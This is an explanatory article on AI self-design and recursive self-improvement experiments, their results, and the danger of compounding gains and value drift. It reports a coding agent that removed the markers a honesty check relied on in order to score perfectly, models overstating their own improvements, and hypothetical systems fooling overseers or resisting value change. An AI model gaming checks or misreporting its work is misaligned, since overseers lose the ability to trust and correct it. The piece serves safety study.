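# Safety limits on AI self-design experiments: when to stop, and what not to test

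## What a self-design experiment is

A self-design experiment is a run in which an AI system modifies itself or builds a successor, and the result carries out the next round. Each completed round is a generation. A company whose engineers use one chatbot to help write the next has begun a self-design experiment only if the new chatbot takes over the job of writing its own replacement, rather than just answering customers. Such runs could show whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and whether the system's values (the goals and limits its behaviour follows) stay the same through the changes.

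The idea is much older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought people would benefit only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

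One run on one system shows little, so researchers can repeat the experiment with increasingly capable systems, which is called a capability series. Capability extrapolation means fitting a trend to the results from weaker systems and using it to predict what stronger ones would do. The danger level is the capability at which nobody could reliably stop or undo a failed experiment. A halt point is a condition the experimenters set in advance for stopping the series. The safety margin is the distance between the halt point and the danger level. Nobody knows where the danger level lies, so in practice any margin is measured from an estimate.

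### What a system can redesign

The shallowest change a system can make to itself is to its instructions. Most chatbots read a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each round, the model reads the current prompt, drafts a new one, holds test conversations with a copy of itself that runs on the draft, and writes an evaluation. It then commits the draft as the next version or declares that it has finished. A model that commits a change also leaves a handover note for its successor. The underlying model stays the same throughout, so deleting the prompt restores the original system.

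One layer down is the program code around the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use the word harness for everything that turns a bare model into an agent that can act: its prompts, tools, memory, stored skills and stopping rules. STOP, one of the systems that Li, Li and Li (2026) review in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Its designers then feed the program its own code, and keep the versions that score best on an estimate of how good their later improvements will be. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own tools, works on the same layer.)

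Li and colleagues set four conditions for what they call recursive self-design, which are close to the definition above. People must be able to inspect and modify the target system; an AI-driven process must propose the changes; results on an outside task must influence which versions survive; and the survivors must be able to start later rounds. They add that not every edit qualifies. A new retry count is weak evidence of redesign, while a new editing tool or a new way of summarising a long history changes how the agent works.

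A deeper kind of self-design changes the training data and the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, speaking at the launch of GPT-5, described a loop in which the previous model helps to generate training data for the next. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with the narrower aim of making models harder to trick into harmful answers. Each round begins with automated attacks on the current model. An automated research process collects the attacks that succeed, tries out training recipes on a small budget, and runs the promising ones at full scale. The version with the largest safety gain becomes the next round's model, provided that it still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. This fits the definition only in part, because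 a fixed search procedure, rather than the updated model, designs the training in each round.

The last object is a whole successor, a new model that the old one designs, trains and tests from the start. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, places this in the future. Only parts of the process exist so far. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the same training run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks that people set beforehand. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training gains, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. The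 small model also does not go on to design anything, so the experiment does not complete a cycle of self-design.

People can read a changed prompt or program line by line, but they can't read changed weights that way. This is one reason an experiment on instructions is much milder than one on training, even when both run for the same number of generations.

### Getting better at getting better

A system can redesign itself many times without getting better at redesign. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes three ways software can change itself. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes the software perform better, usually by tuning it against some measure, but keeps the same basic method and soon meets diminishing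 returns. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to also be better at producing the next.

Yampolskiy's example of the middle level is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%. The gain ratio, which is one generation's improvement divided by the previous generation's, would then be 0.15. After a few more passes, nothing is left to gain. These figures are illustrative, but anyone who has optimised software will recognise the pattern. Yampolskiy also excludes growth by purchase, because a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself, though one that invents a faster kind of memory might have. In 2015 he knew of no working example of the recursive kind.

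The levels can be hard to tell apart in practice. If an agent's test score climbs from 20% to 50% over many generations, the later versions may be better designers, or design work of the same quality may simply have gone on for longer. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a swap test that separates the two explanations. Researchers take the procedure that made the changes in an early generation and the one from a late generation, run both on the same starting system with the same budget, and compare the successors they produce. If the late procedure yields the better successor, the improver itself has improved. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test over successive generations and find that the advantage grows.

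All three of Yampolskiy's levels can occur in a self-design experiment, because the definition requires only that the result carry out the next round. The experiment tests whether it does so any better than its parent.

### Who decides what counts as better

Every loop of this kind needs an evaluator, a mechanism that scores a candidate version so that the loop can keep or discard it. Chen, Wang and Qu mainly distinguish loops by whether the system can change the evaluator's criteria. In bounded self-refinement, the evaluator is fixed and sits outside the system, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a benchmark with known answers. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also rewrites the criteria, and nothing external keeps them fixed. Chen, Wang and Qu expect the bounded kind to settle down, but the open-ended kind has no such tendency in principle.

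ReSI is on the bounded side because its evaluation protocol never changes. Stroganov's experiment has no outside test. In one variant, the model is told to create a better version of itself and is left to define "better". It also writes the prompt, chooses the test questions and grades the answers.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite two cases that show how a loop's own signal can fail to track what it is supposed to measure. In a study of self-play, where a model trains on tasks it sets itself, the model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed flat. In a robotics study, change after change passed the loop's tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Neither system was close to dangerous, but someone watching only the internal scores would have reported steady progress in both.

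Chen, Wang and Qu find that nearly all of the papers in their survey study the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the outcomes. Loops that validate and apply their own changes without human review are rare, and loops that rewrite their own definition of improvement are rarer still. They note that their survey misses any work the leading companies have not published.

### Near human level, and how close the laboratories are

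"Near human level" here means close to the ability of skilled human researchers at AI research, regardless of the system's other abilities. A system could qualify despite being very bad at contract law, but beating every living chess player would not be enough. The definition is this narrow because each generation helps design the next, so only improvements in designing and training AI systems benefit the next round.

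AI research requires several abilities, which have advanced unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. In one project, Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

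A second test measured judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models are getting good at catching researchers' mistakes, but that is a much smaller achievement than out-thinking researchers in general.

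Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without an AI model, though the company suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic's figures describe a laboratory where AI does much of the work and people still decide what the work is for. In October 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. These are the companies' own measurements,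 goals and forecasts, and outsiders can check few of them.

### The three key assumptions

Most expectations about self-design, hopeful or fearful, rest on three claims, the key assumptions:

1. Improvement compounds, or it does not. (People plan on one or the other.)
2. Values are preserved across generations.
3. A roughly aligned designer corrects its own errors in its successors. ("Aligned" means that the system pursues what the people responsible for it want.)

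The case for compounding has a simple logical form, which Yampolskiy takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. If a system can build a slightly more capable one, and if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design, then repeating the step leads to superintelligence. Everything hangs on the second "if". Should it fail, self-design goes the way of the supercompiler and levels off, and people who planned for an explosion will have paid for precautions they did not need. The opposite mistake costs more. If developers count on levelling off and improvement compounds, each generation brings a larger change than the last, while the people checking the results work at the speed they always did. (Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. That slows the loop for as long as the company insists on the review.)

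If values are not preserved from one system to the next, examining the first system carefully reveals little about the tenth. Zheng and colleagues start from a modest form of this problem, in which safety training that works on one version of a model does not necessarily carry over to the next. Yampolskiy points out that even a mathematical proof of safety covers only the code it was written for, so each rewrite would need a new proof. Small risks also accumulate over many handovers. If each of 50 handovers independently has a 99% chance of preserving the system's values, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%.

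That calculation assumes that nothing ever repairs a bad handover. The claim about self-correcting designers, from Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), rejects this assumption. Ordinarily, he argues, an agent will build successors that share its own preferences, so a flaw in the first system persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent instead helps people find and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. Even if it has only a rough picture of what its overseer wants, the picture will include the overseer's wish for it to become more accurate. The agent therefore builds successors that are closer to the overseer's wishes than it is. This is called a "basin of attraction" because a whole range of imperfect starting points leads to the same place, as a ball released anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom. Christiano concedes that some small errors would still push a system out of the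 basin, and that developers would have to build systems whose likely successors stay inside it.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks the basin picture hides the main difficulty. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears there, and further lake tests won't show them how the ship would handle a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The storm stands for the conditions an AI system faces once it has redesigned itself repeatedly and thought at length about its own goals. In his view, a cooperative AI designer does not help much, because it too has to guess which of its present habits will fail under conditions it has not yet met. Christiano's argument is mostly about a designer's willingness to repair its successors, whereas Gillen questions whether the designer can tell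 what needs repair. If it can't, it could pass on its flaws without meaning to. Gillen concludes that this route is nearly guaranteed to fail, but he relies on rough estimates from imagined designs and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk.

If the self-correction claim is false, the loop does not help developers with alignment. They would have to fix the first designer's faults before it built anything, including faults that no test had yet revealed.

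Experiments can test any of the three claims directly or indirectly. A direct test runs the loop at or above the suspected danger level. An indirect test uses weaker systems, toy worlds or isolated parts of the loop. Stroganov's work with prompt-writing models and ReSI's training rounds are both indirect tests.

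## What the experiments run so far have found

In published experiments, AI systems have rewritten their own instructions, edited the program code around a model, and trained on answers they had produced. None of these systems was near the danger level, because the researchers could switch off and delete every resulting system. The experiments show how self-modification loops behave and some of the ways they fail.

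### Rewriting instructions

Stroganov ran the prompt-writing loop 54 times, with three runs for each combination of six models and three tasks. In the "freedom" task, the model had no goal and could stop straight away. In the "happiness" task it had to make itself happier, and in the "improvement" task it had to make itself better. It had to decide for itself what "happier" and "better" meant. A run ended when the model declared it had finished, or after 20 rounds.

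In one of the happiness runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first prompt was 269 words long and its second was 371. Sonnet then cut the prompt to 188 words, then to 73, then to 50. The sixth prompt reads, in full: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet tried it in more than 15 scenarios, found no loss compared with the 50-word version, and said it was finished.

Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, after about three rounds on average. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine (11%). The 20-round limit might have hidden a later stopping point, so Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to round 101, and it still hadn't stopped. For most of that run, its prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words while the wording kept changing. In round 50, GPT-4o claimed a significant improvement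 in empathy and ethics, but it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Pioneering" for "Innovative". The task also made some difference, with 15 of the 18 freedom runs stopping on their own but only 7 of the 18 improvement runs.

To find out whether the changes were improvements at all, Stroganov ran a blind audit of 76 comparisons from the improvement runs. In each one, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged every pair again in the opposite order, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it survived the swap. (Gemini-3 Pro is missing from the audit because Google no longer offered the model.)

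| Model | Runs it ended itself, out of 9 | Own drafts it rejected | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o rewrote its prompt for a hundred rounds without one detectable improvement in the sample. GPT-5.1 made itself worse more than twice as often as it made itself better, usually because its prompts kept getting longer and made its answers wordier and vaguer. The two Claude models were the best self-editors, but they improved mainly with their first prompts. Five of Opus's seven wins came from its first prompt, when the alternative was no prompt at all. In the six comparisons of later changes by the two Claude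 models, two changes made the model better, two made it worse and two made no difference.

Each model asked its copy a question once and treated the answer as conclusive. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations for any mention of chance variation in their own tests and found none, so they seem not to have accounted for the possibility that a single test could be misleading. To check that its next version would refuse dangerous requests, GPT-5.1 asked it for instructions for making weapons. The new version refused, but the questions triggered a policy warning from OpenAI.

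The models' stated values changed less than the wording of their prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's, which suggests that the values came from the original training rather than from the loop. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared from the prompt at some point; Sonnet's eight-word prompt, for example, no longer mentions helping anyone.

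These results don't prove that values survive self-modification. Stroganov measured the wording about values in the prompts, but a model can behave badly with the word "honesty" in its prompt, or stay helpful after the word "help" is dropped. The audit did compare behaviour, but it had the model under study judge which answer served the request better. The weights never changed, so each model's safety training stayed in place for every draft. With only three runs per combination, the percentages are rough. Stroganov also discloses that Claude, the model family with the best results, helped write the paper.

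Written values can affect a system's work, at least when it cannot edit them. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents that worked under different written value sets, such as "openness" and "conservation". When the agents had to keep their values, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as wide as when they could revise them in every round. When revision was allowed, the openness agents did worse and the conservation agents did better. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the agents' written values became more alike or stopped influencing the work.

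### Rewriting program code

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started from a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent could change only the code around the model, whose weights stayed fixed.

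In each round, the loop picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents that still work. It is most likely to pick high scorers with few offspring, but it can pick any agent. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then takes a short coding test. If the copy can no longer edit code, the loop discards it, because it could neither solve tasks nor produce further versions. Otherwise the copy takes a longer test and joins the archive.

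After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were sensible engineering, such as letting later agents view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single line, or make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also helped a model that had played no part in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

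Li and colleagues collect the results of control runs that test how much of this gain depended on the agents getting better at redesign. In one, the original agent designed every new version, so the designer never improved, and the best SWE-bench score was 39%, which accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained. The remaining 11 points suggest that improved agents were better designers, though comparing two final scores can't show whether their advantage grew from one generation to the next. In another control, the loop kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and the score reached just 23%. The archive, which people had designed and the agents could not edit, therefore made more difference than self-improvement did.

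The best agent's line of descent also included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A drop in the score is therefore weak evidence that a loop has run out of improvements.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host computer, with strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could change only their own code, and the archive preserved every step so that people could trace a change back and undo it. The researchers reported no harmful behaviour in the main experiments.

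One agent cheated in a side experiment. The underlying model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and the researchers ran the loop for 150 rounds to fix this. They scored each agent with an automatic check for signs of such false claims. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Its false claims continued undetected, and selection by score alone would have favored it over the honest agent. This is reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents after finding that cheating was more common when agents could read it.

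In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a failure can persist after tests have exposed it. Their programs decide whether an agent has permission to act. Suppose a program checks the agent's permission before every action. An AI editor, told to make the program cheaper to run, changes it to remember the answer and check again only when the access token changes. The new version passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which lets somebody further up the chain withdraw permission without changing the token. When that happens, the edited program still lets the agent act, while the original correctly stops it.

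The researchers introduced changes of this kind into 48 runs that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and managing the archive. In 22 of them, the loop still selected an unsafe program at round 100, even though the archive always contained a correct one. The unsafe programs had earned high scores before the rules changed, and the loop kept using those scores. When the researchers rescored everything under the new rules, the loop selected a correct program in all 48 runs. A separate set of tests still found unsafe behaviour in three of those programs, so rescoring can miss problems that its tests don't cover.

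Old scores are not the only way for a failure to persist. Sometimes the current program fails its tests and so does every proposed replacement. If the loop's rule is to keep the current program until something better passes, a program that everyone knows to be unsafe stays in use. This happened in 14 comparisons, and the failed program stayed unsafe in all of them. Going back to the original program restored safety every time. (Where no earlier program passes either, the loop can pause until one does.)

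Repairs also left fewer programs unsafe when they started from the original version. For 42 failed programs, the researchers had AI editors work on either the failed version or the original. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the editors worked on the failed version, but only one when they worked on the original.

In a larger set of runs, those that used full testing and those that went back to an earlier safe version both still ended with correct programs that cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the cost of the tests.

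Results differed sharply between editors. In a related set of 72 runs, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted actions, while those of Qwen3 Coder, an open model, stayed correct. Perhaps a stronger editor finds more shortcuts and so builds in more assumptions that can later fail. But three editors are too few to tell, and Qwen did worst at repairing failed programs. The editors never changed during a run, so the experiment shows how failures persist in a loop but not what happens when the editor is evolving too.

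### Changing a model through training

After a round of training, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour what has changed. Zheng and colleagues did this for four models trained with ReSI, their loop for making models harder to trick into harmful answers. They tested the models with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of a conversation and that the loop had not trained on. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. It succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models they tested for comparison.

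ReSI limits lost abilities and needless refusals relative to the initial model, which guards against slow decline. If each model were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to lose 2% of some ability, ten rounds could remove about 18% without any model failing the check. When no candidate passes, the loop keeps the current model and ends.

ReSI selects for safety, though, so its success is little evidence of what happens to safety when a loop selects for something else, such as coding skill. A smaller experiment tested more directly how selection changes a value. The researcher first trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a taste for risky gambles in one version of the experiment and a tendency to write insecure code in another. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred.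 The model then trained on those two, and the researcher measured the value again on a separate set of prompts before the next round.

Two measurements taken in the first round, together with the starting mix of answers, predict where the value ends up. The first measurement is spread, the amount by which the six answers differ in the value (their standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1). The second is agreement, the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. Multiplying them gives the expected shift:

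average value among the kept answers − average value among all six = spread × agreement

Suppose the answers average 0.5 for risk-taking, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5. The kept answers should then average 0.65. After training on them, the model should score about 0.65, and the next round starts from there. If all six answers are equally risky, the judge's choice can't change the value. If the judge tends to pick more cautious answers, agreement is negative and the value falls. The value can rise even when the judge isn't selecting for risk, as long as the answers it picks for other reasons tend to be riskier.

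The simple rule, which repeats the calculation with the first-round numbers, predicted a run's final value well, with an average error of 0.118. A forecast of no change had an average error of 0.431, which is also the average distance between the starting and final values. That is more than two-fifths of the whole scale, and most of the movement came in the early rounds.

The main weakness was that agreement drifted as training changed the answers the judge saw. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, some values rose and others fell, which no forecast from first-round agreement could have predicted. Changing the judge also redirected a value in a single trial, where a value that had climbed near the top of the scale began to fall after the researcher switched to a judge that always preferred less risk. The loops were short, the models were small, and the insecure-code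 version measured what the model said about its coding habits, which may not match the code it writes.

### Evidence on the three key assumptions

Self-training experiments give the clearest figures on whether improvement compounds. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that trained on tasks it had written itself and took an 889-question exam after each of three generations. The starting model answered none of the questions. Three separate runs answered a combined 103 after the first generation, 172 after the second and 209 after the third. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports four runs in which a model trained on its own solutions that had passed an automatic check. The best score the model could reach with the checker's help rose in every round, on both an easier and a harder set of problems, but it rose less in the second round than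 in the first.

| Experiment | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Gain ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Frontier Must Grow*, three runs together | 103 | 69 | 37 | 0.67, then 0.54 |
| *Teacher-Free Self-Training*, easier problems | 7.2 | 1.9 | – | 0.26 |
| *Teacher-Free Self-Training*, harder problems | 5.1 | 2.8 | – | 0.55 |

All four ratios are below 1. If k stayed at 0.54 in the exam experiment, all later generations together would add 37 × 0.54 / (1 − 0.54), or about 43 more correct answers, however long the loop ran.

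Gain ratios are unreliable when the gains are small. In one of the self-training methods that *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines, average accuracy on a set of problems went from 55.0% to 59.0%, then 59.1%, then 60.6%. The first gain ratio is 0.025 and the next is 15. The 15 comes from dividing a gain of 1.5 points by a gain of 0.1, but seen alone it could be mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion. The averages also hide how much the model forgot. By the last round, it had learned to solve 149 problems and lost the ability to solve 106 others. Some apparent progress can also come from how the test questions are worded. In earlier runs from *The Frontier Must Grow*, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers worded the questions neutrally, because the model had mainly adapted to the training loop's wording.

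None of these self-training loops changes its training method, so they all belong to Yampolskiy's middle level, where he expects diminishing returns. They are good evidence that this kind of loop slows down, but we can infer little from them about a system that can redesign the method. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to such a system. Its 11-point advantage over a fixed designer is the best sign among these experiments that redesign can help later redesign, though it doesn't show that the gains grow.

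The results on whether values are preserved seem to conflict, but the experiments let the loop change different things. Stroganov's models could rewrite only a prompt, and the values they stated mostly held. The planted values were in weights that training changed in every round, and they moved a long way. When the loop could change a value, the value moved roughly where selection pushed it. Preservation therefore depends on the judge as well as the model, and a developer who wants a value to last has to know what the judge rewards by accident. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the formal results on goal preservation concern idealised agents, and the experiments cover only short sequences of updates. It is still unknown what happens over longer sequences when the improvement mechanism itself changes.

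The experiments have barely tested the claim that a roughly aligned designer corrects its own errors. There are small examples of a model catching a mistake in its would-be successor. In one of Stroganov's happiness runs, Claude Opus asked a draft version of itself what it would change about its prompt. The draft complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared too often. Opus pointed out that the word did not appear at all, and the draft admitted that it had made this up. GPT-5.1, however, repeatedly approved versions without noticing that they gave worse answers. In the permission experiments, AI editors repaired many unsafe programs, but people had written the rules and supplied the tests that exposed each failure. These repairs are slightly relevant to Gillen's doubt about whether a designer can tell what needs repair, but they don't test Christiano's idea that a corrigible designer would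 want to make the repair, because the editors were instructed to follow the rules.

Experiments with systems this weak cannot answer some questions. The small models in the value experiment showed no sign of working out that the judge's choices would change their values, so they had no way to resist. A more capable system might work this out and shape its answers to preserve its values. Spread and agreement would then describe the answers it chose to give, and the forecast could fail when people most needed it. The reward hacking was also easy to deal with, because the agent was in a sandbox and its edit was a few lines of readable code. People could simply delete the results of these runs, so the runs cannot show how a failure would unfold at the danger level.

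## Why the danger grows as systems near human researchers

Systems near human level would be harder to manage than the ones in these experiments. Each generation might gain more than the last. People would leave more of the design work to the system, so they would have fewer chances to catch mistakes. The system might be able to fool the people who decide whether to keep it, and it could produce research faster than anyone could read it. Each of these worries has a serious argument against it.

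### Improvements that compound

Suppose the first generation of a self-design experiment adds d points to some measure of research ability, and the gain ratio k stays constant, so that each later gain is k times the last. After n generations, the total gain is

d + dk + dk² + … + dkⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

whenever k is not exactly 1. If k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total settles at d / (1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. These are the totals when the first gain is 10 points:

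| Gain ratio (k) | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | no limit |

After three generations, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are only 27 and 33, and noisy test scores could easily hide the difference.

A loop with a gain ratio below 1 can still be dangerous. At 0.9, the gains shrink with each generation, but the system still ends up 100 points above where it started. If the danger level were 60 points above the start, the system would pass it in the ninth generation.

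The ratio also depends on the scale. A system that improves by 10% each generation has a gain ratio of 1.1 if researchers count raw points and 1 if they count percentages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this kind of feedback, points out the same problem in chess. Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a chess program whose rating rises linearly is also improving exponentially, if we measure its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who reports a gain ratio has to say which scale they used.

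Why should k rise as systems approach human level? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the feedback through algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy ideas first. They also produce a more capable model, which can do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress speeds up without any extra researchers or computers if

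direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

With made-up values of 0.4 for the direct effect, 0.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, and 0.8 for the effect of capability on research, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so percentage growth slows down. If the effect of capability on research rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and percentage growth speeds up. That effect is also the one most likely to rise as systems near human level. When a model can only write code, research is still limited by the people who choose the experiments and interpret the results, because they work no faster than before. That limit goes away once a model can do all three.

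The same economists give the best reply to the compounding argument. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, each point has made it about 9% more productive. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

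They also describe several shortages that could hold the figure down. If a laboratory gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, it has ten times as many ideas to test on the same machines. Training data could run short, and so could computing power for the final training run. If models remain poor at choosing research problems, human judgement would limit progress. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

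The 9% is a rough figure because it rests on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI, and Anthropic suspects that its staff overestimate this. The true figure could be lower, which would strengthen the reply. But the 9% describes the models of 2026, and the feedback should be stronger near human level. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists write that the evidence for any of these shortages is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

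Nor would the change necessarily be visible when it came. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a number that works rather like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is how much one more unit of capability would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it, χ is the share of that gain left after reviews, failed tests and queues for chips, and σ is how much harder the next unit is to achieve. If the value of the expression is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones, and if it is below 1, the effects die away.

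Suppose a is 10%, χ is 0.5 and σ is 8%, so R is 0.625. If the company speeds up or drops its reviews and χ rises to 0.9, R becomes 1.125. The loop is now above the threshold of 1, even though the model is no more capable. Burtsev shows that amplification starts from almost nothing at this threshold, so at first it looks like ordinary progress.

R is closely related to the gain ratio, k, but the two can differ when the budget grows. If a company keeps buying more chips, each generation may gain more than the last even though R is below 1. Researchers who want to use k to measure self-amplification therefore have to hold the budget fixed.

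Assessing laboratories one at a time can also mislead. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's advances, together they have an R of 1.1, although neither would reach the threshold alone. However, research may get harder as the loop advances, and in Burtsev's model this can end a period of amplification. The danger then depends on how far the system has advanced by then.

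Time also limits growth. Designing, training and testing a successor could take months, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. It probably can't shrink that far, because some steps will always take a while. This rules out the most extreme mathematical models, but growth could still be fast enough to cause disaster. If each generation added the square of the current capability, a system that started at 1 would go to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four generations of equal length. Long generations help safety by giving people time to examine each new system and stop before the next one. Very large jumps would make that time less useful, because people would have no experience with systems of intermediate ability.

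### Errors that accumulate

Even if each handover between generations is 99% reliable, a value has only a 61% chance of surviving 50 of them. For a 95% chance, each handover would have to be 99.9% reliable. If generations also became shorter, 50 of them might pass before anyone had properly studied the first few.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), explains how a capable designer could fail to pass on its own goals. For example, developers might train a system to make paper clips. Training rewards whatever tends to produce paper clips, so the system may come to value bending metal for its own sake. If it then trains a more capable successor with an exact copy of the scoring rule that trained it, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, collect large rewards for casting, and come to value that instead. The successor would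 be an improvement under the scoring rule but a failure by the first system's standards, because it would no longer bend metal.

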